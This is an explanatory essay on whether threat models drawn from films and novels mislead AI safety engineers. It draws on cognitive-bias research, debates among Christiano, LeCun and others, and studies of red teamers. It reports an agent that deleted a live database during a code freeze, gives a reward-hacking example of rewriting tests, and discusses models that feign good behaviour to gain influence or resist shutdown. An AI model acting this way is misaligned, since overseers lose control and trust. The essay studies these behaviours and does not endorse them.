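# Do Threat Models Taken from Fiction Mislead AI Safety Engineers?

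## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of finding out how AI systems could cause harm and preventing it. Engineers at AI companies do much of this work before a product goes on sale. Outside auditors check some of it, and regulators decide which parts the law requires. All of them have to choose what to look for because nobody can test a system for everything.

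Many people meet dangerous AI in stories long before they read about a real system. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who ban machinery for fear of what it may become. Films have since made a few plots familiar, in which a machine rebels, someone makes a machine evil, or a master computer runs everything. Some critics suspect that these plots influence experts too. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* makes a strong version of this claim. It says science fiction "can trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves," and traces the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about AI to the release of *Transcendence* (2014), a film in which a researcher becomes a dangerously powerful AI.

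The accusation that threat models taken from fiction mislead AI safety engineers is hard to check because it combines claims about psychology with claims about engineering. Separating them requires defining some terms.

### Terms

A threat model is a stated account of what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen and what harm would result. People use it to decide what to test and guard against. A threat model for a bank's chatbot might describe a fraudster who hides instructions in a message, which the chatbot obeys, leaking a customer's balance. In computer security the threat is usually an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses that sense in discussing cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling more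 broadly, to include harm without an attacker. Fiction requires the broader sense because the danger there often comes from the machine itself. A fiction-derived threat model takes its actors, motives or causes from stories rather than from analysis or incident data. An example is a plan to guard against warehouse robots that grow resentful of their workload.

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as a chatbot confidently stating an invented fact. The same error can do very different harm in a school essay and in a patient's notes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey study, uses failure modes as its frame because they stay largely stable across settings, while risks change.

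An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A deployed system is one in real use by customers, staff or the public rather than under test; for example, a coding assistant that paying customers run on their own projects is deployed. An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, often with little human oversight. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on how agents lose control, cites a July 2025 case in which a deployed coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The failure mode was that the agent broke a standing prohibition.

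A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which developers score models. Casper and colleagues give the example of a set of software tasks, some of which take a human professional seconds and others hours. An audit is a formal review of whether a system or an organisation meets a standard, as when an outside firm checks that a developer ran every safety test its own policy promises. Auditors may use benchmarks, but they can also probe a system by hand or examine how the developer ran its tests. Threat models come before both, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can write a test for it, and this is where a misleading story could do damage.

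The tests are meant to detect misalignment and reward hacking, neither of which requires a model to be hostile to people. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, like an assistant that has learned to flatter people who wanted accurate answers. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding model is told to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

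Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as would happen if a model copied itself to servers its developer couldn't reach. Usage varies widely, however. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also include a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control erodes. *The Missing Boundary* uses the phrase for a much smaller failure, in which an agent exceeds its authorised limits during a legitimate task. A reader who sees "loss of control" in a headline may well imagine AI ending human rule, even if the researchers only measured whether an agent broke an instruction.

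### Three plots, and stories that do not fit them

In the rebellion plot, a machine turns on its makers of its own will, often to survive. This will was added fairly late. According to an essay from Aberystwyth University on machines in stories, older creations, such as the golem of Prague or the enchanted servant in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", run out of control without wanting anything. The robots of Capek (1923), in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the English version of the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", do have a will. A factory sells these artificial workers by the hundred thousand, and they rise up across the world and leave one human alive. In *The Terminator* (1984), the rebel is Skynet, a military computer network that judges all humans a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. LaBossiere, in *Sci-Fi AI*, finds that in such stories,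 usually either robots rebel because people mistreat them or military systems strike first in what they take to be self-defence.

Even the founding example, Capek's play, is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. According to the synopsis in the 1923 edition, the factory's head of physiology secretly changed the robots' formula because the manager's wife wanted them to be more like people. A safety engineer would call this an undocumented change to a product already on the market. He altered only a few hundred robots, but the ringleaders of the revolt came from this group.

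In the evil-programming plot, the machine does harm because someone built or altered it to do so. In *Metropolis* (1927), the inventor Rotwang gives his robot the face of Maria, a preacher the workers trust, and sends it to incite them to wreck their city. In *Alien* (1979), a spaceship's science officer turns out to be an android under secret company orders to bring home a lethal creature, whatever happens to the crew. These machines do what their masters want, so the problem is malicious use rather than misalignment.

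In the master-computer plot, one central machine controls everything, and the outcome depends on whether people can switch it off. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is the classic case, although its heroes lose. The United States hands its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside a mountain with its own reactor. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile. The merged machine later announces that it rules the world. Programmers try to overload it during routine maintenance, and it has them shot.

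Plots about revolt and plots about misalignment overlap. LaBossiere mentions Colossus alongside Skynet, as a military system that controls its creators' weapons. Yet the story of Colossus is closer to misalignment than to revolt, because its designers wanted it to prevent war and it does so, by means that none of them would have accepted.

Other well-known works fit the three plots badly or not at all. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of its crew, and the film leaves the motive unclear. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL has a general duty to report information accurately but a specific order to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts in charge, and that with the crew dead it would no longer have to lie. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer cannot tell a game from a war. A teenager breaks into it, thinks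 he has found an unreleased video game, and starts a simulated nuclear exchange that the computer keeps trying to win with real missiles.

In some stories, the harm doesn't require an advanced machine. In Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), which the Aberystwyth University essay retells, a book club bills a member for a copy of *Kidnapped* he has returned. A clerk miscodes a record, the debt becomes a kidnapping charge and then a murder charge, and another miscoding delays his pardon until it is too late. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of machine decisions across 783 works of science fiction, lists misread instructions and conflicting goals, as well as self-preservation, among the causes of bad decisions.

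"Science fiction" is therefore too broad a category to blame. The claim makes more sense if it is about the three famous plots, or about what people remember of them. For example, a viewer may forget that HAL was given contradictory orders and remember only its red lens.

### Four links

Invented events are no evidence about real machines, but that point of logic does not show that anybody's work has suffered from it. For threat models from fiction to mislead safety work, four things have to be true:

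1. Stories shape what people believe about the risks of AI.
2. They do so among professionals, the people who build, test, audit and regulate AI systems, and not only among the general public.
3. Those beliefs decide what gets tested, audited and regulated.
4. The result departs from how AI systems really fail.

The claim about engineers fails if any of these statements is false. Films might frighten the public while engineers take their threat models from accident reports. Or films might influence engineers for the better, by prompting tests that turn out to matter, in which case the first three statements are true and the fourth is false. A film could still affect regulation without changing any engineer's mind, because legislators answer to voters and the film could sway public opinion.

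A threat model can be wrong in more than one way. The simplest error is to include a risk that does not occur. For example, a team that screens warehouse robots for resentment wastes its time, but this does no other harm unless the time was needed elsewhere.

Missing a risk that does occur is worse. A team that expects threats to resemble fictional villains might never test for a miscoded record. An engineer who dismisses a danger because it sounds like a film is also basing the threat model on fiction, and can miss a real risk as a result.

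An engineer can also expect the right outcome from the wrong cause. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* dismisses as "just silly" Hollywood's idea that machine consciousness will spontaneously turn evil, but it still treats advanced AI as dangerous because it may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. Both accounts end with machines at odds with humanity, but the first would lead an engineer to look for malice and the second to examine the machine's objective. In HAL's case, a monitor for hostility might have raised an alarm once the killing was near, while checking its orders for contradictions could have removed the cause before launch. A mistake about the cause is hard to notice because, when something does go wrong, the story seems to have come true.

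### What evidence could settle each link

Researchers can test whether stories change beliefs by showing a story to some people and not to others, then comparing their answers. Surveys help less, because people who already fear AI may seek out frightening films. For professionals, the main evidence is surveys of researchers and studies of what they write. This evidence needs careful reading, because an engineer may mention HAL in a paper as a joke, or have a film in mind without ever mentioning it.

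The effect of beliefs on practice can be seen in what benchmarks and audits cover, and in hearings, speeches and bills. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined manifesto-style texts from three camps: people who warn of an AI catastrophe, accelerationists who want the technology unleashed, and critics who stress present-day harms. They argue that such narratives can enter policy-making by leaving less room for other approaches. Because these texts are not fiction, the study addresses how beliefs might reach regulation but not where the beliefs came from. Test coverage may not reveal their source either, since an engineer could write the same test for AI takeover after watching *The Terminator* or after working through an argument about badly chosen goals.

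Evidence of how AI systems really fail comes from investigations of single cases and from incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes incidents (actual harms) from hazards (potential harms). Comparing these records with the list of tests shows where attention doesn't match harm, but a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A fault that occurs a hundred times a year and costs $1,000 each time has the same expected yearly loss, $100,000, as a disaster that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring each year and would cost $10 million, yet the disaster may be missing from the records for decades.

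Experiments on AI models further complicate the fourth link. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, including fiction. If a model picks up behavior from stories about machines, then fiction changes how AI systems fail as well as how people expect them to fail, and the real failures are no longer an independent standard for judging the stories.

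## The argument that stories distort risk judgement

Anyone who claims that films such as *The Terminator* distort judgement about risk has to explain how a story can affect people who know it is fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known explanation in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is to treat events in a story as observations about the world. Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to the entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning.

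### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky starts by pointing out that a novelist has to decide what happened, while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit to not knowing. He parodies a novel written like a forecast, with a hero who carries a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%) onto an alien ship. Nobody would read a whole book of this, so even a conscientious author picks one path through the future and fills it with details. The audience then refers to all those details by a short name, such as *The Matrix* (1999), the film in which machines keep people in capsules. The name hides how many separate guesses the story contains.

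Yudkowsky thinks that viewers treat the *Terminator* films more like a historical case from another planet than a prediction they believe. He points out that they did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet attacks. But when told that somebody may build a very clever AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself making a similar mistake. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who had never existed.

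His more serious complaint is about the questions people ask. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a 2001 film about a robot child. Yudkowsky thinks such a question does harm before anyone answers it, and he explains why by counting bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Ten such answers are enough to single out one possibility among 1,024, and the first eight narrow the field to four, so most of the information is needed just to get a possibility onto the shortlist. Someone who opens with "Will AI put us in capsules?" has shortlisted a very specific possibility without any of that information. A company makes the same mistake if it begins a safety meeting with "Could our warehouse robots rebel?" The team may correctly answer no and end the meeting without asking what else the robots could do.

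Yudkowsky's argument rests on anecdote and introspection. He had no experimental measurements of how much a film changes people's estimates. The general psychology behind the argument has firmer support.

### Why detail convinces

The availability heuristic means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with seven-letter words. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so words with "n" in that position are the larger class. But students given a minute to list "-ing" words produced 6.4 on average, while students asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter produced only 2.9. Other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain, and their median answers were 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7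 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

The heuristic is likely to go wrong when people think about advanced AI. The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that both experts and the public draw on films because history has few examples of technology threatening to end the world. People who worry about a machine taking over remember Skynet, whereas a bank that worries about fraud can remember actual frauds.

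A second effect is that added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. By the conjunction rule of probability, two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, but people often judge otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version with just these two options, 85% of respondents chose the feminist bank teller (cited in Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010), even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

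Professionals made the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Adding the invasion made the suspension part of a story by giving it a cause.

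The arithmetic for a film plot is simple. Suppose that an army puts one AI in charge of its missiles, the AI begins to make plans of its own, its operators try to switch it off, it launches the missiles, and a band of survivors defeats it. Give each of these five details a probability of one half, assuming that the ones before it have happened. The probability of the whole plot is then

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32, or about 3%.

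If a story has five details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is only about 33% likely. Each new scene makes the story more convincing but less probable. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests counting the details that futurists add to their predictions.

A disaster can be probable even if each story about how it might happen is improbable. Ten mutually exclusive plots, each with a probability of 3%, have a combined probability of 30%. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who think in scenarios underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Engineered systems often fail in this way. If a product has 50 independent faults, and each has a 2% chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A safety team that considers the faults one at a time, as stories, may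 find none of them worth worrying about.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say that the results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary life. Some respondents may also have understood "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The wording does affect the error rate. In a question about heart attacks and age, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when asked for percentages. Only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men had each characteristic, and 11% did when also asked to estimate the number of men over 55 first. This is encouraging for engineers, who can break a scenario into parts and count.

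### What a plot needs

Drama adds particular kinds of detail. A thriller, for example, usually needs a villain with a motive. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman, with 1 as the most probable. The statement that he had killed an employee received an average rank of 3.17. Other students saw the same statement with "to prevent him from talking to the police" added, and they ranked it as more probable, at 2.90 on average. An added motive may likewise make a machine that kills in order to survive seem more likely than a machine that just kills.

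A plot also needs a climax, and usually a hero who has some chance of winning. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. An engineer who expects the film version might rely too much on switching the machine off once trouble starts, and do too little to prevent irreversible harm.

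A threat model requires none of these things, only a route from a fault to a harm, and the route can be dull. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The cause was that its inputs wrongly included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the good validation results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

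### Two reasons to reject the Terminator

Many AI experts dislike comparisons with the *Terminator* films, but for different reasons. Some think an AI takeover is so unlikely that talking about it only distracts from more ordinary harms. Others think a catastrophe is quite possible but that the films describe it badly.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that fear of an AI takeover distracts people from AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical applications. They say that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply the goal. Humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in their view the makers of these systems can give them whatever goals they like.

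Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to treating AI as a separate species and not as a tool. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also give a reason to expect an early warning. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anybody trusted it with something important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect discrimination, job losses, surveillance and concentration of power to do serious damage without any takeover.

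In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that AI failure will probably not look like the stereotype, which he describes as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He offers two other scenarios, neither of which requires a machine that is conscious or hates anybody.

In his slow scenario, AI makes people far better at achieving whatever they can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Police forces that use AI to reduce complaints could end up suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Companies maximising profit could manipulate their customers. For a while people correct the worst abuses, but the systems grow too complicated for anyone to follow. There may be no moment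 when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, so the scenario would not give a story a strong climax. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

Christiano's faster scenario bears on the arguments of Zador and LeCun and of Narayanan and Kapoor. Developers train a model by trying many variations and keeping whatever scores well. A model whose goal is influence has a reason to score well, because good scores are how it gains influence. Training could therefore favour a drive for power that nobody intended, even though the model has never been through natural selection. Such a model would also behave well on small tasks for as long as this helped it gain influence, so it would pass the early tests that ought to catch the paperclip robot. Christiano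 didn't know how often training would produce models like this.

The disagreement is largely about whether dangerous systems show detectable signs of danger while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's direct reply to them, rejects the idea of separating out "speculative" risks and giving them low priority. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face has since given both sides a real case to explain.

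Regulators cannot just compromise between the two views. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the concentration of power, which worries them more. Making AI widely available would have the opposite effects.

Other writers who take catastrophe seriously also reject the malicious robot as a threat model. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that the danger comes from indifference, and points out that humans hunted the sea mink to extinction without wishing to exterminate it. He also complains that critics attack film plots and believe they have refuted the researchers. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) says that the danger is obedience, as when a system follows its instructions exactly but its makers specified the wrong thing.

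### In defence of the films

A pseudonymous writer, skluug, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is dishonest and bad strategy for people worried about AI to disown the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat, and in the second it attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down. Both accounts suggest self-defence rather than the hatred of humanity that critics usually complain about. AI researchers would call this instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all have reason to avoid shutdown, since a system that is off can't achieve anything. Skluug thinks advocates deny the resemblance mainly because they are afraid of sounding silly, and that audiences will suspect them of hiding something if they say "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and then describe machines killing everyone.

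The journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), but says the useful part of the films happens mostly off screen. He sets aside the androids with shotguns and keeps Skynet, which he reads as carrying out an instruction to eliminate threats. He also thinks the films are right about politics. Sarah Connor, the heroine, tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it, but the third film reveals that she has only delayed it. He argues that this is because armies will not stop building such systems while their rivals continue.

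Both writers are mainly concerned with communication, and Yglesias admits he is unsure how much public awareness matters. Their defence also depends on knowledge from outside the films. They keep Skynet's motive and discard the time travel because they already know the arguments about AI, and someone who didn't know them could easily do the reverse. Experts also disagree on what the stories are about. Zador and LeCun cite HAL as a machine that kills to preserve itself, while the Brookings commentary presents HAL as a machine that follows its mission too faithfully, and those readings lead to different tests.

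Avoiding the films' scenarios can also cause mistakes. A Vox article presented Christiano's scenarios under a headline saying that AI disaster would not look like the Terminator. It presented the "influence" that his machines seek as persuasion. A commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that readers were getting the impression that no robot armies would be involved. Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken, said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and conceded that his faster scenario "really is more like Terminator". He could not tell whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or resulted from it.

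The strongest precedent for taking wild scenarios seriously comes from outside AI. In 2004 the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the government's most important failure had been one of imagination. Officials had not properly analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about this, and he credited Tom Clancy's novels more than warnings from the intelligence agencies. We can't tell from one case how many other thriller plots would have wasted his time, but it does show that a novel can contain a threat that professionals have neglected.

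### Hypotheses and probabilities

One compromise is to let fiction suggest hypotheses and use evidence to set their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman gave similar advice about scenarios, which they thought useful for stimulating the imagination but potentially very misleading as the main way of assessing probabilities. Their forecasters illustrate both points. The analysts who considered only a break in relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, the scenario gave the other group a good reason to think a break more likely. The mistake was the first group's low estimate for a break, which should have been at least as high as the other group's estimate for a break and an invasion together.

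But the compromise fails if stories also affect which hypotheses come to mind. For example, a system might have 100 plausible failure modes, five of which resemble films, and a team might have time to test only ten. If the five film-like ones come to mind first, they take up half the tests. The team's mistake is in how it drew up the list, so even perfect probability estimates for those ten would not correct it. The team would still ignore the other 90 failure modes, none of which resembles a film.

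The remedy is to make the list in other ways too. Engineers can start from records of past incidents, or from system safety, a discipline Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, in which analysts systematically study a whole design for ways it could cause an accident. An idea from a film is then just one more entry and does little harm. Realistic scenarios written by experts should also be treated as single entries. Another commenter on Christiano's essay worried that his vivid story would stick in readers' heads and that they would take it for the main risk. Christiano himself wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

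Evidence may also be unable to establish how probable an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities have no sound basis, since forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do. The estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. People may then judge a disaster's probability by how easily they can picture it. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by testing for specific behaviour, such as whether a particular model resists shutdown under particular conditions. The result will not depend on where the idea for the test came from.

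For the same reason, a claim's resemblance to fiction is no evidence against it. Suppose writers had a 90% chance of inventing the rebellion plot whether or not the danger was real, because it makes good drama. Then the plot's existence is not evidence for or against the danger, and anyone who put the risk at 10% before hearing of *The Terminator* should still put it at 10% afterwards. The five-part missile plot is improbable because all five parts would have to happen, and it would be just as improbable in a government report.

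## Whether researchers and engineers draw on fiction

A safety team will spend half its tests on film-like failures only if its members think of films when they list what to test. Studies of AI stories can't show that this happens, but they show what someone who knows the stories well might think of first. Interviews with AI researchers and searches of their papers provide more direct evidence. The most relevant evidence comes from people who test AI systems, and there isn't much of it.

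### What the stories contain

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
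| Power over others | AI turning against us |

In their account, whether a hope gives way to its matching fear depends on control. For example, an army that commands an AI weapon has power over its enemies, but if it loses command of the weapon, it may face an uprising. Only the fear of an uprising matches the rebellion plot, so stories about AI contain a wider range of worries than the famous films suggest. However, we cannot tell from a list of categories how often viewers encounter each one, and because the sample includes non-fiction, some of the worries may not come from stories.

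The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops that the society and a Cambridge research centre held with more than 150 experts, including AI scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The participants thought that popular stories in the English-speaking West favour humanlike machines and extreme outcomes, utopia or disaster. The report records their discussions and is not a systematic review. It also mentions an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI.

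*SciFi-Benchmark*, a newer count, classifies 12.0% of the machine decisions it collected as deceptive and only 3.0% as accidental. Its sample also includes nonfiction books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

Other writers have examined what stories about AI leave out. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) points out that AI's demand for energy and rare minerals is among the most striking facts about it, yet is rarely prominent in fiction. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) and found that they wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI. The interviewers did not check the scholars' beliefs about existing stories against the stories themselves. The Royal Society report suggests that the gap exists because problems such as biased decisions and fragile digital infrastructure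 are hard to turn into a compelling plot.

If engineers took their threat models from fiction, we would expect those models to include plenty of deception and revolt but few dull faults.

### What AI researchers say about their reading

The main study of professionals is *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study in which Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the futures a technology could bring about.

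In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, Dillon (2022) describes a researcher who said Isaac Asimov's robot stories made them want to work on robots that can reason. Another, who worked on network technology, said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not supplied their ideas. The influences were not all science fiction. A researcher who studies emotion in computing credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of human behaviour.

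None of the six areas is identifying risks. Ethical thinking and imagining futures are the closest, and a threat model could start there, but the published examples do not include a researcher who tested for a failure because of a novel. *The Terminator* comes up as one of the stories researchers have to deal with when they talk to the public. Some use such stories as a starting point for explaining why real AI is different, though Dillon says the stories sometimes influence researchers too.

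Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. Dillon says the six areas need further testing. She also warns that claims of direct influence are often apocryphal or exaggerated. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people commonly say he invented it in a story.

Dillon's observations about community may matter more for safety than the individual anecdotes. One major British AI centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. The interviews suggest that white Anglo-American men wrote most of the works that researchers share. Dillon worries that this could exclude people from the field. Shared reading could also weaken a safety review, because five engineers who have read the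 same ten books may all overlook the same dangers.

In earlier interviews by Feher and Veres, members of Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Coalition mentioned science fiction when they discussed possible negative events, according to Vicsek and Pinter's *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). These mentions suggest that fiction influenced the members' views but don't establish it, since people can mention a film without believing it. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students with no technical background, and about a third of them used a well-known title as shorthand. When asked to imagine a negative future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The students typically used films to illustrate an idea rather than to predict what would happen, and members of the coalition may have been doing the same.

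### Science fiction in computing papers

Published papers provide a larger sample and don't depend on anybody's memory. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers published from 1982 to 2017 in the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers. They looked for six spellings of "science fiction" and "sci-fi" and found 175 mentions in 83 papers. They then read those papers and set aside 31 in which the mention was trivial, such as one about a film recommender that listed science fiction as a genre.

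That left 52 papers, or 0.9% of the total. Of these, 21 named a particular work or author, such as *Star Wars*, *Dune* or H.G. Wells, and the other 31 referred to science fiction in general. The largest group, 16 papers, was about design research, which includes using invented scenarios to develop ideas. Only ten papers, or about one in every 580 searched, were about robots and AI.

The researchers sorted the papers by topic, not by whether an author cited a story as an inspiration or a warning. They quote examples of both. A 2008 paper credits *Dune*, in which travellers cross the galaxy by folding space, as the inspiration for a way of folding a large display so that distant parts appear side by side. A 2009 paper on disagreements between people and machines takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut, and mentions that HAL's disobedience led to the crew's deaths.

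A paper's mention of a frightening film may also have nothing to do with the researchers' own fears. One of the 52 papers reports interviews with 22 people who attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a machine. When asked about AI, most described watching science fiction films, and they mentioned Skynet, HAL and *The Matrix*. A simple count would attribute these references to the researchers, although the interviewees made them.

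The search probably also missed some references, since a paper can discuss Skynet without using the words "science fiction". Searching for film titles instead can return hundreds of irrelevant results for a word like "Terminator" or "Avatar". Jordan and colleagues suspect that explicit references represent only a fraction of fiction's influence on the field. They may be right, but their count can't confirm it, and some of the references they found may be only decorative.

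Asking authors whether they draw on fiction would help. *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2018), a plan for a doctoral thesis, describes the existing evidence as typically anecdotal. It proposes analysing 1,400 engineering papers that mention science fiction, with later studies interviewing researchers about why they cite it and what reservations they have about doing so. If engineers think that mentioning a film makes them look unserious, fiction's influence may be hardest to see in safety papers.

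Some critics are more confident. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) asserts that fictional depictions influence how researchers and developers imagine what their technology can do. It cites developers' use of magical or superhuman language, such as calling the Go-playing program AlphaZero "superhuman". But AlphaZero does play better than any human, so the word is accurate, and fiction isn't needed to explain why developers use it.

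### Where testers get their lists of harms

None of these studies is about the people whose threat models are in question. No published survey or interview study appears to have asked safety engineers, red teamers or auditors whether films or novels influenced their lists of risks. This gap is the main weakness in the claim that fiction misleads them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for instance, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and which arguments changed their minds, but it was not designed to trace their beliefs to stories.

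The closest evidence concerns red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. The interview questions included how each person categorised harms.

The ten people who reused existing collections often kept those collections' categories. One used BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts malicious questions into 14 kinds of harm. Those who started from scratch typically chose categories from published taxonomies, which are organised lists of risks. One participant, whose research assessed models against the European Union's AI Act, fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another had collected real users' attempts to misuse a chatbot and grouped them into six types of risk. None of these sources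 was a film or novel. Participants also used personal judgement, and one tester concentrated on illegal advice because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities.

Organisations that test AI systems give similar accounts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that the choice of areas to test can draw on early evaluations of a model, past content policy problems, and expected uses. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends focusing on harms likely to occur in the real world. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes testers who organise their attacks using taxonomies of technical and social risks.

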